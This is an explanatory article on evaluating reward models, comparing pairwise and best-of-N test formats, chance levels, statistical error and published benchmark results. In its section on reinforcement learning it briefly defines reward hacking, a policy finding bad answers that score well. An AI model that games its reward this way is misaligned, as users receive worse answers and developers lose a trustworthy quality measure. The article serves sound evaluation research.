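# Pairwise and best-of-N tests of reward models: candidate counts, chance levels and real selection

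## Reward models and the two ways of testing them

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers of language models need this score because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, and people can't grade every answer a model produces during training. So developers collect human judgments on a limited set of answers and train the reward model to predict them. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model whose answers the reward model scores is called the policy.

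Errors in a reward model's scores affect the answers that users read, so developers want to check the model before they rely on it. The usual test checks whether the model scores a good answer above a bad one to the same prompt. Some newer tests compare the good answer with several bad ones, which changes what a given accuracy percentage means.

### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at scoring answers consistently out of ten but better at saying which of two they prefer, so most preference data consist of comparisons. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, though some projects ask for a ranking of four or more. Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Developers typically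 replace the final layers, which predict the next word, with a single linear layer that outputs one number.

The data hold choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r is the score. The probability that people prefer the first answer is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each score. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first term shows that only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for the first answer gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

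Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is log(1 + e^d), where d is the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher and about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When the rejected response scores much higher, the loss is roughly equal to d.

Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the comparisons don't fix a zero point. A score of 1.8 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. It is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, which is why tests of reward models nearly always compare answers.

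The theory behind Bradley-Terry reward models is weaker than their popularity suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model was developed for matching players in games, whereas preference data contain only sparse comparisons of a few prompt-answer pairs. They considered it unclear why the model should carry over, even though it works well in practice. *Lecture 8*, from the website of a textbook on RLHF, traces the justification for representing preferences as a single number to the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, then lists the ways in which real preferences break the theorem's conditions. Preferences change over time, depend on framing, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any reward model that gives each answer a single score will get at least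 one of the three comparisons wrong.

Instead of using a scalar reward model, some developers prompt a general language model to compare or rate the answers. These language-model judges raise their own scoring problems, which are discussed later.

### What people do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N selection. Sample N answers to one prompt from the policy, score each of them, and return the answer with the highest score:

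$$\hat{y} = y_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

In best-of-N sampling, if four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a sampling method and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It requires N times as much generation as producing a single answer, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques when they apply extra computation to a query. Rejection sampling, a related method, generates and scores answers in the same way, then fine-tunes the policy on the top ones.

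Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write the objective as the expected score over prompts and the policy's own answers, optionally with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy. Researchers hope that real quality rises with the score. When quality falls instead because the policy has found bad answers that score well, they call it reward hacking.

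Selection only requires the reward model to score the right answer highest, by any margin, among samples from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because an answer's probability rises or falls according to how far its score is above or below the policy's current average. The policy changes during training, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it scored at the start.

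The most convincing test would be to run the whole training process with each candidate reward model and evaluate the resulting policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but also prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore use cheaper tests on fixed answers.

### One item in both formats

Take an invented item. The prompt reads: "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey?" A reward model gives four answers these scores:

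| Answer | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 35 minutes | correct | 1.8 |
| 3 hours 35 minutes | wrong | 0.6 |
| 2 hours 25 minutes, with tidy step-by-step working | wrong | 2.1 |
| 2 hours 75 minutes | wrong | −0.4 |

A pairwise test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, such as "3 hours 35 minutes". The reward model scores the correct answer 1.8 and the wrong one 0.6, so it passes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a probability of about 77% that the correct answer is preferred.

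The four-answer item adds the other two wrong answers, and the reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones. It fails because the tidy but mistaken working that gives "2 hours 25 minutes" scores 2.1, higher than the correct answer. The reward model and its scores are the same in both tests, but the pair left out that wrong answer. If the pair had happened to use it as the rejected response, the pairwise item would have failed too.

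So the result of a pairwise item depends on one wrong answer, whichever one its designers picked, while the result of the four-answer item depends on the highest-scoring of three. A test item has one chosen response and k rejected ones. With k = 1 it is a pairwise test, and pairwise accuracy is the share of such items in which the chosen response scores higher. With k of 2 or more it is a best-of-N test, where N counts all the candidates, so the train item has k = 3 and N = 4. Both formats discard much of the information in the scores. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10, and the order of the wrong answers doesn't affect the result.

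The formats also differ in their chance level, which is the score that random judgments would get. It is 50% with two candidates, as Lambert and colleagues note for their pairwise benchmark, and 25% with four candidates and one correct answer. In general, with one correct answer and k rejected responses, it is 1/(k + 1). A score of 55% is therefore barely above chance on pairs but more than twice the chance level on four-candidate items.

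### A format and a use with the same name

In work on reward models, "best-of-N" can mean a test format or a way of producing answers, often within the same paper. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a "Best-of-N" test set, which they say was inspired by best-of-N sampling. They then checked it against actual best-of-N sampling, in which reward models picked among five sampled answers. Because the two share a name, a reader could mistake the correlation they report between them for a correlation of one measure with itself.

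In a best-of-N test, the reward model passes or fails on a fixed set of labelled candidates, usually with exactly one correct. The candidates may come from a dozen different language models, and some may be written by hand. In best-of-N selection, the reward model chooses an answer for a user from fresh, unlabelled samples, normally drawn from a single policy. Several of these samples may be correct, or none.

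The two tests can give different results on the train item. Suppose the policy samples those same four answers plus a fifth, which also says "2 hours 35 minutes" but explains it better and scores 2.4. Selection now returns a correct answer. The reward model still ranks the mistaken working above the first correct answer, so it would still fail the four-answer test. A reward model can also pass a test item but fail at selection, if the 32 fresh samples include a wrong answer that the item's writers never thought of and the model scores it highest.

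Frick and colleagues tested selection directly. For each prompt in the correctness part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), they sampled 32 answers from one language model and checked each automatically, for example by running unit tests on code. They then plotted how often the reward model's pick was correct as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32. These "best of K" curves can bend downward, because more samples raise the chance of a correct answer but also of a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Several of the sampled answers may be correct, and picking any of them counts as a success. Yet the comparison table in a later benchmark paper, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), puts PPE's correctness set under the same "Best-of-N" heading as tests with one correct answer and a fixed list of wrong ones. The notation also differs between papers,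 since Frick and colleagues use K for the number of samples and Shang and colleagues use it for the number of rejected responses.

### How benchmarks came to use several wrong answers

Before 2024, people who trained reward models mostly tested them on held-out parts of old preference datasets. According to Lambert and colleagues, human labellers disagree so often on that data that accuracy reaches at most about 60 to 70%. Their benchmark, RewardBench, appeared in March 2024 and avoided much of this noise by using pairs in which one answer was better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected code. They tested over 80 models on it and published a leaderboard, and pairwise accuracy became the common measure.

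Objections to pairwise tests soon followed, several of them in October 2024. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued that a single comparison is too little evidence to judge a reward model. They introduced RewardMATH, which sets one correct solution against nine incorrect ones and counts a success only when the correct solution ranks first. The project page describes this all-or-nothing rule as fairly strict and adds the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit, such as one half for a correct solution ranked second.

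*AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics problems with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the eight extra wrong answers, because the source of the solutions changed too. In RewardBench, a human wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 the incorrect one. Human solutions tend to be shorter and to skip steps, so a reward model could do well by recognising the style. RewardMATH uses a GPT-4 rewrite as its correct solution, which removes much of that clue.

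RMB, the benchmark Zhou and colleagues released the same month, allows a cleaner comparison because both formats draw on one pool of prompts and answers. They objected to pairwise accuracy because a reward model used in training has to reward high-quality answers, which takes more than settling a binary preference. Each of their lists has one winner and at least two losers. On helpfulness, Eurus-RM-7b, a scalar reward model, passed 81.8% of the pairs and 67.9% of the lists. Lower scores are expected under the lists' stricter rule and don't by themselves make the lists a better test.

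RewardBench 2, by many of the same people as the original RewardBench, came out in June 2025. Malik and colleagues moved to four candidates, one chosen and three rejected, in five of its six domains, and cited the lower chance level of 25% as one reason. The sixth domain allows several correct answers. RM-Bench, M-RewardBench and reWordBench, which build on the first RewardBench, all kept two candidates. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues still described ranking accuracy as the primary metric for reward models. They count an item as correct when the chosen response scores higher than all K rejected responses. K may be 1, so the definition covers both pairs and larger sets.

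## How accuracy changes with the number of rejected answers

A reward model that picks the correct answer in 76% of pairs will pick it in fewer than 76% of four-answer items, even if the extra wrong answers are no harder to reject than the first, because each one is another chance to fail. So when a benchmark adds candidates and scores drop, part of the drop comes from the number of candidates and the rest from the new prompts and answers. Separating the two requires an estimate of how much the larger number of candidates would lower the score by itself.

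### From one comparison to k

Take a scalar reward model and an item whose chosen response has the score s. Suppose that the scores of the rejected responses are independent and follow a common distribution, and let F(s) be the share of that distribution below s. F(s) is then the probability that the chosen response beats any one rejected response. To pass the item, it has to beat all k of them. With s fixed, the k wins are independent, so the probability of passing is F(s) to the power k. Accuracy over the whole test is the average of that quantity:

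$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s)^k\right]$$

When k = 1, this is the pairwise accuracy, a. Some prompts have more tempting wrong answers than others, so F can differ between prompts, and the average is then taken over prompts as well as chosen scores.

If the scores are random, the chosen score comes from the same distribution as the rejected ones, so F(s) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of F(s)^k is then 1/(k + 1), which is the chance level.

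Raising pairwise accuracy to the power k underestimates accuracy on items with k rejected answers, because the k comparisons all involve the same chosen score. Beating one wrong answer is evidence that the chosen score is high, which makes a second win more likely. In an example worked out below, the chosen response beats the first wrong answer 76% of the time, the second 83% of the time when it has beaten the first, and the third 87% of the time when it has beaten both. Multiplying these rates gives 55% accuracy on four-answer items, compared with 44% if the three comparisons are treated as independent.

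By Jensen's inequality, the average of a k-th power is at least the k-th power of the average. The two are equal only if the chance of a win is the same on every item, which is never true of real test items.

### Numbers from a bell curve

To get actual percentages, you have to assume a shape for the scores. The simplest assumption puts the rejected scores on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chosen scores on the same curve moved up by d. The larger d is, the better the reward model separates good answers from bad ones. Accuracy is then

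$$A_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^k\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. For k = 1 the integral simplifies to Φ(d/√2). For k = 3 and k = 9 the values below come from numerical integration. The last two columns show the shortcut, for comparison.

| d | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 | a³ | a⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
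| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 39.3% | 19.9% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 2.33 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 76.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy falls fastest over the first few added rejected answers. At d = 1, going from one rejected answer to three lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and going from three to nine lowers it by another 21. The shortcut of raising pairwise accuracy to the power k becomes less accurate as k grows. At k = 9, it gives the d = 1 model an accuracy of 8.5%, below the 10% expected from random scores.

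A best-of-N test also usually produces wider gaps between models' scores than a pairwise test, though it measures nothing new about the models. The models at d = 0.5 and d = 1 are 12 points apart on pairs and 16 points apart with four candidates. The gap between the models at d = 1 and d = 2.33 grows from 19 points to 33.

Psychologists have long used the same integral for multiple-alternative forced choice, a standard perception experiment. A listener hears, say, four intervals, one of which contains a faint tone, and must pick the one with the tone. In the usual theory, each interval leaves an impression of varying strength, the tone raises the average strength by d′ ("d-prime"), and the listener picks the strongest impression. If you replace the tone with the chosen response and the impressions with reward scores, the two problems are identical. Psychologists use d′ to compare experiments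 with different numbers of alternatives. In principle, d could do the same for tests of reward models, but only as far as the bell curves describe the scores.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

Reward scores needn't follow a normal curve, and the rejected responses to one prompt may well have related scores, but some limits hold regardless. Let m be the number of rejected responses to an item that score above the chosen one, assuming no exact ties. The reward model passes the item when m = 0. Pairwise accuracy over the same k pairs is a = 1 − (average m)/k, so it depends only on the average of m.

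A failed item has an m of at least 1 and at most k. So the share of failed items can't exceed the average of m, which is k(1 − a), and can't be lower than the average of m divided by k, which is 1 − a. Therefore

$$1 - k(1-a) \;\le\; A_k \;\le\; a$$

Accuracy reaches its upper limit when every chosen answer that loses to one rejected answer loses to all of them. It reaches its lower limit when no chosen answer loses to more than one rejected answer. With k = 3 and a pairwise accuracy of 75%, four-candidate accuracy can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At a pairwise accuracy of 95%, the range narrows to between 85% and 95%.

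In RewardMATH, k is 9, so by these limits a reward model that won 95% of the pairs would pass at least 55% of the items, whatever the distribution of its scores. The normal curve would put it at 77%. A model that falls from 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs to 30% on RewardMATH, as in the AceMath comparison, must be losing far more than 5% of the RewardMATH pairs, so the change in the solutions explains a good part of the drop.

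### Same pairwise accuracy, different result

Between those limits, accuracy depends on how a model's errors are spread across prompts. For example, a reward model might be perfect on half the prompts, such as those about code, and give random scores on the other half. Its average accuracy would be 75% on pairs (100% on the first half and 50% on the second) and 62.5% with four candidates (100% and 25%).

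A model that is moderately good everywhere, with scores that follow the normal curves and d = 0.95, also wins 75% of pairs but passes only 53.7% of four-candidate items. The difference is larger with ten candidates, where the uneven model passes 55% of items and the even one passes 33%.

Changing the test format can therefore change how models rank. An even model with 78% pairwise accuracy would rank above the uneven one on pairs but below it with four candidates, where it would get about 58%. It would need about 81% on pairs to match the uneven model with four candidates. Neither ranking is wrong, because a pairwise test gives credit for each rejected response that the chosen one beats, even if another rejected response beats the chosen one, whereas a best-of-N test gives no credit for that item.

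Increasing the number of rejected answers is certain to stretch the accuracy scale, but it can reorder models only if their errors are distributed quite differently. Only data can show how common such differences are among real reward models.

### Two formats in RMB

RMB offers a first check, because Zhou and colleagues scored 19 reward models on both pairs and lists. The benchmark has about 17,000 pairs and 3,800 lists. On average, scores were 17.5% lower on the lists. Their score table shows that this means percentage points, since the relative fall is larger. Some of the results on helpfulness:

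| Model | Type | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | language-model judge | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | scalar | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | language-model judge | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | language-model judge | 75.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | language-model judge | 61.3% | 28.9% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | scalar | 56.2% | 35.5% |

Model rankings differ between the pairwise and list tests. InternLM2-20B-reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro tie on pairs but are five points apart on lists. Skywork-Critic-70B trails GPT-4o by six points on pairs and matches it on lists. The clearest reversals involve language-model judges, to which the formula above applies only loosely. A judge in RMB compares the winner with one loser at a time and has no fixed score for each answer. Its mistakes in separate comparisons can therefore be closer to independent, which would pull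 its list score towards the shortcut's too-low estimate. The average drops from pairs to lists fit this explanation, as judges lost 19 points on helpfulness and 22 on harmlessness, while scalar models lost 17 and 16.

The scalar models' accuracy falls about as much as expected from the added rejected responses. Eurus-RM-7b scores 81.8% on the helpfulness pairs, from which the normal curve gives 71.2% with two rejected responses and 64.0% with three. Its actual accuracy on the lists is 67.9%, and the other seven scalar models also score between their two predictions. This check is only rough because the lists vary in length. The chance level varies with length too, and is 33% with two rejected responses and 25% with three.

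The pairs and the lists also differ in which answers they include. GPT-4 had rated every answer in the shared pool from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. They describe no such limit for the lists, where the winner needs only a higher rating than each loser. Some lists may therefore contain losers rated too far below the winner to qualify for the pairwise set, which would make the fall in accuracy look smaller than it should.

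Zhou and colleagues argue that lists distinguish reward models better than pairs do, because the 19 models' scores differ more on lists. The standard deviation between models is 12.1 points on lists and 7.6 on pairs for helpfulness, and 13.2 on lists and 6.9 on pairs for harmlessness. But the stretching described above would widen the spread in any case. A wider spread is useful only if it increases by a larger factor than the noise in the scores, so the comparison also needs error bars, which the next section covers.

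Zhou and colleagues also find that the two formats agree well on helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and much less well on harmlessness, where it is 0.65. The harmlessness figure is suspect because the score table gives each of the two Skywork critic models exactly the same harmlessness score on pairs and lists, 61.4% for the larger and 57.8% for the smaller. On helpfulness, the same models score 11 and 12.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. Zhou and colleagues cite the equal scores as a sign that critic models do better on lists than on pairs. But if the lists were made from the same pairs, a model's two scores would be equal only if every chosen response that lost to any rival lost to all of them. It would be remarkable if this happened for two models, to three digits, and on only one half of the benchmark. A copying error in the table seems more likely, though the pairs and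 lists are separate sets, which leaves some room for coincidence.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the formats on harmlessness comes from the two critics' rows, which may be wrong. Recomputing the rank correlation from the published harmlessness scores gives 0.65 for all 19 models, as reported, and 0.91 for the 17 models left when the critics are excluded.

### The same answers scored both ways

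A cleaner test would keep the prompts, the answers and k fixed and change only the scoring. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *RMGAP*, although they built the benchmark to test whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long. A language model then wrote a request to match each answer, so that each answer was the best fit for one request. For instance, when the task was to define armed robbery, someone drafting legal documents should get the terse answer, and someone preparing a workshop for teenagers should get the chatty one.

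Every request has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so k is always 3. Each of the four answers is the chosen one in turn, so a reward model that ignored the request and always preferred the same style would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% with four candidates.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and judges. The table compares the results of four scalar models with what the normal curve and the shortcut predict from their pairwise scores.

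| Model | Pairs | Four candidates, normal curve | Four candidates, shortcut | Four candidates, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 46.9% | 34.3% | 49.16% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 43.6% | 30.5% | 45.28% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68% | 38.0% | 24.6% | 39.26% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 25.15% |

The normal curve predicts the scores well. RM-Mistral-7B scores at chance in both formats, as expected. For each of the seven scalar models above chance, the actual score is one to just over two points higher than predicted, while the shortcut is off by 14 or 15 points.

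The prediction is always slightly low, which makes sense if the models are better on some prompts than on others, like a mild version of the uneven model above. Results by subject are consistent with this. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B wins 73.1% of pairs on chat requests and 73.2% on safety requests, but with four candidates it gets 56.1% on chat and 53.4% on safety. Its errors are evidently more concentrated on certain requests in chat than in safety.

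The pairwise and four-candidate formats disagree about which model is better in only four of the 276 possible match-ups between the 24 configurations. Each of the four is between neighbours in the pairwise ranking, at most 1.7 points apart, and involves a language model that ranks all four answers at once. One disagreement is over first place, which goes to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on pairs (69.97%) and to Qwen3-235B, used as a judge, with four candidates (49.27%). Zhou and Li's conclusion gives both figures as the results of "the best-performing model", although they belong to different models.

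The fall from 70% pairwise accuracy to 49% in best-of-N selection is about what the larger number of candidates should produce by itself. A model that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs should pick the best of four about 47% of the time, and the best scalar model did slightly better. On this benchmark, the two scores therefore measure nearly the same thing. Zhou and Li suggest that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily translate into good best-of-N selection, and they read the fall as a sign that reward models struggle with several candidates, but their data don't support a separate weakness of that kind.

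That result may not hold for other benchmarks. Zhou and Li kept correctness constant and varied only style, using four clearly distinct styles, so their test has no persuasive wrong answers, such as a tidy but mistaken calculation. On a test that mixes easy items with items containing one very persuasive wrong answer, models can differ more in which items they get wrong, and the formats could disagree more often.

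### How much of the 20-point fall is format

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, according to Malik and colleagues. The increase from two candidates to four is a likely cause, but Malik and colleagues also replaced most of the prompts with unpublished ones from real users and added domains such as factuality and precise instruction following. One of the six domains, Ties, has its own scoring rule and counts for a sixth of the average.

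For a model near the top of the old benchmark, the change from pairs to four candidates explains the smaller part of the drop in score. If we assume a normal curve, 95% on pairs becomes about 88% with four candidates, a loss of 7 points. By the general limits, which don't need that assumption, a model that won 95% of the pairs within RewardBench 2 would pass at least 85% of its four-candidate items, a loss of at most 10 points. If a model drops from 95% to 75%, at least half of the drop must therefore come from harder material or from the scoring of Ties.

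The picture changes for weaker models, because the format takes more from a middling score than from a high one. Malik and colleagues published scores on both benchmarks for 17 reward models that they had trained themselves. Four of them show the range:

| Base model and preference data | RewardBench | Normal curve, four candidates | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu data | 88.9% | 76% | 72.6% |
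| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 88.3% | 75% | 67.1% |
| Tulu 8B RL, Skywork and Tulu data | 83.7% | 67% | 68.5% |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data only | 76.2% | 55% | 55.5% |

On RewardBench 2, the first model scores 3 points below what the format alone would predict, and the second scores 8 points below. The last two match the prediction or slightly exceed it. Across all 17 models, including some that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences, accuracy drops by an average of 20 points, compared with the drop of about 18 that the normal curve predicts.

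The format may explain less than nine-tenths of the fall, because the prediction starts from an average over several domains, which overstates the effect. For a model with 95% accuracy on one domain and 70% on another, predicting each domain separately and then averaging gives 68% with four candidates, while predicting from the overall 82.5% gives 65%. A correction of that size would bring the predicted fall closer to 15 points.

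The agreement could also be partly luck, if some of the new domains are harder than the old ones and others are easier. Domains within RewardBench 2 do differ in difficulty. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest scorer in the paper, gets 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, and 66.3% on precise instruction following. Both domains have k = 3, so the number of rejected answers can't explain the 32-point gap.

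New answers can lower accuracy even when the test format stays the same. RM-Bench keeps RewardBench's format and reuses its prompts, but its answers differ in style and length in ways meant to mislead. The same 17 models score an average of 13 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. The Llama-based model at the top of the table drops from 88.9% to 70.1%, a larger drop than on RewardBench 2.

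For a middling reward model, the format could account for most of the 20 points, and for one at 95% it accounts for about a third. A more precise estimate would require the pairwise accuracy on the RewardBench 2 items themselves. This needs no new answers or labels, because the reward model has already scored all four candidates. The pairwise accuracy is the share of the three rejected responses that the chosen one beats, averaged over the five domains with the four-candidate format. Subtracting the four-candidate score on the same domains would give the effect of the format.

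## Chance level, headroom and statistical precision

A reward model that assigns scores at random gets 50% on a pairwise test, so nearly all useful scores lie between 50% and 100%. A model scores well below 50% only if it reliably prefers the worse answer. Such models are rare, but Malik and colleagues deliberately made some by training on reversed preferences, and one scored 21.9% on RewardBench.

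Pairwise tests have only 50 points between chance and a perfect score, which makes it hard to distinguish models near either end. Lambert and colleagues found that small reward models could get 100% on some parts of the original RewardBench, while many models scored close to 50% on harder parts. Of the top 20 open models in their paper, 13 scored at least 95% on the Chat section, which has 358 pairs. A model that scores 99.4% on that section has made two mistakes, and one that scores 96.9% has made eleven. On the Chat Hard section, which contains trick questions and subtly wrong answers, three of the same 20 models scored 47.1%, 49.1% and 50.7%.

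Small subsets make weak scores even harder to distinguish from guessing. Three of the six parts of Chat Hard have fewer than 50 pairs. A model that guesses at random on 46 pairs will score between about 36% and 64% roughly 95% of the time, so a model that scores 60% may have some real ability or none.

Malik and colleagues give two reasons for preferring four candidates and a 25% chance level. This format leaves more headroom for scores to rise as developers improve their models. It should also make scores more robust on the hardest subsets, where models may be close to chance. The bell-curve model from the previous section supports the first reason much more strongly than the second.

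### Which models gain from a lower chance level

The table shows how far above chance a reward model performs in each format. As before, d is the gap between the average chosen score and the average rejected score, in standard deviations.

| d | Pairs | Points above 50% | Four candidates | Points above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 7.0 | 31.8% | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 13.8 | 39.3% | 14.3 |
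| 1 | 76.0% | 26.0 | 55.2% | 30.2 |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 35.6 | 70.2% | 45.2 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 42.1 | 82.3% | 57.3 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 48.3 | 95.6% | 70.6 |

For weak models, in the top two rows, the lower chance level with four candidates makes almost no difference to how far accuracy is above chance. At d = 0.25, accuracy is a little closer to chance with four candidates than on pairs. The two distances are equal at about d = 0.36, where accuracy is 60% on pairs and 35% with four candidates, and they differ by only half a percentage point at d = 0.5.

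Adding two wrong answers to a pair lowers the chance level by 25 points, but it also lowers the score of a weak model (d = 0.5) by 24.5 points. A model at d = 2 loses only 10 points and one at d = 3 loses less than 3, so both end up much further above chance. Most of the extra range above chance therefore goes to models that were already good. Moving from d = 2 to d = 3 raises a model's score by 6 points on pairs and by 13 with four candidates.

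The headroom is real, but wrong labels reduce it. Suppose that 2% of rejected answers are really better than the chosen one. A perfect reward model would then score 98% on pairs and about 94% with four candidates, because each four-candidate item has three rejected answers that could be mislabeled.

In a database of benchmark results, Stanford AIMS Lab marks the pairwise test *RewardBench* as saturated and the four-candidate benchmark by Malik and colleagues as not saturated. The new format can explain only part of this difference, because the newer benchmark's material is also harder.

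### Correcting for chance

A common way to allow for guessing is to imagine that the model knows the answer to a share q of the items and guesses on the rest. If the chance level is c, its score s will be q + (1 − q)c. Solving for q gives the chance-corrected score:

$$q = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

Guessing now scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, whatever the format. A model that does worse than guessing scores below 0, with a minimum of −1 on pairs and −1/3 with four candidates.

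The correction works for the uneven model from the previous section, which was always right on half the prompts and random on the other half. That model scored 75% on pairs and 62.5% with four candidates, and both scores become 50% after correction. The moderately good model also scored 75% on pairs, but it scored 53.7% with four candidates, so its corrected scores are 50% and 38%. These differ even though the model is the same, because the formula assumes that a model is either always right on a prompt or picks at random, whereas this one has a small advantage on every prompt.

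Real reward models seem to be closer to the second case. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that produces a distribution of scores for each answer. When each answer was rated by the average of its distribution, the model scored 80.0% on RMB's helpfulness lists with two candidates and 68.2% on those with three. The chance levels are 50% and 33%, so the corrected scores are 60% and 52%. Based on the two-candidate score, the normal curve predicts 68.7% for three candidates, very close to the measured 68.2%.

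Chance correction helps show how much of a score could be guesswork, but it is a poor way to compare a pairwise score with a four-candidate one. It usually makes a reward model look worse with four candidates, even when the model is equally good at both tests.

Precise Instruction Following, one of the hardest domains in RewardBench 2, is where the correction changes the picture most. Each prompt carries a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of four answers satisfies it. Of the 21 leading models in the 2025 paper, 18 score between 35% and 55%. Here are seven of the 21:

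| Model | Score | 95% interval | Chance-corrected | Pairwise score at the same d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 58.9–73.6% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 54.4–69.4% | 49% | 80% |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 46.7–62.1% | 39% | 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 42.3–57.7% | 33% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 44.4% | 36.7–52.1% | 26% | 68% |
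| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 34.2–49.5% | 23% | 66% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 35.0% | 27.6–42.4% | 13% | 60% |

The last column uses the normal curve, which is only a loose guide for language-model judges such as Gemini and Claude. The column helps readers who are used to pairwise results and might see 42% as failure. A model of that quality would get about 66% on pairs, which is mediocre but clearly better than guessing.

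Some systems have since scored higher on this domain. The highest newer figure comes from *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026), a paper on judging answers against learned lists of criteria. It reports 81.9% for its own method and 64.1% for a Skywork reward model, or 76% and 52% after correction for chance. Three rubric-based judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) are still near the bottom of the table, with scores between 34% and 45%. The best systems still have room to improve, and the weakest judges are close enough to chance for the size of the subset to matter.

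### Error bars on 160 prompts

The intervals in the table are wide because the domain has only 160 prompts. If you drew another 160 prompts of the same kind, the score would come out somewhat different. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score s on n items it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A 40% score on 160 prompts has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 40% plus or minus 7.6 points. Correcting for chance lowers the score to 20% and widens the margin to plus or minus 10 points. Narrowing the uncorrected interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 1,025 prompts.

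All seven intervals in the table lie above the 25% chance level, so none of these models appears to be guessing. Ranking them is harder because some differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.4 points, or seven prompts, and their intervals mostly overlap.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether Skywork's lead is real, because both models answered the same prompts. The comparison depends only on the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If Skywork passed 23 prompts that Gemini failed, and Gemini passed 16 that Skywork failed, Skywork's lead would be 7 out of 39 disagreements. That is 1.1 standard errors (7 divided by the square root of 39), which could easily be luck. If the models disagreed on only seven prompts and Skywork passed them all, the same lead would be 2.6 standard errors. The split can't be worked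 out from the published percentages, but anyone can count it from the results for individual items in the Stanford database.

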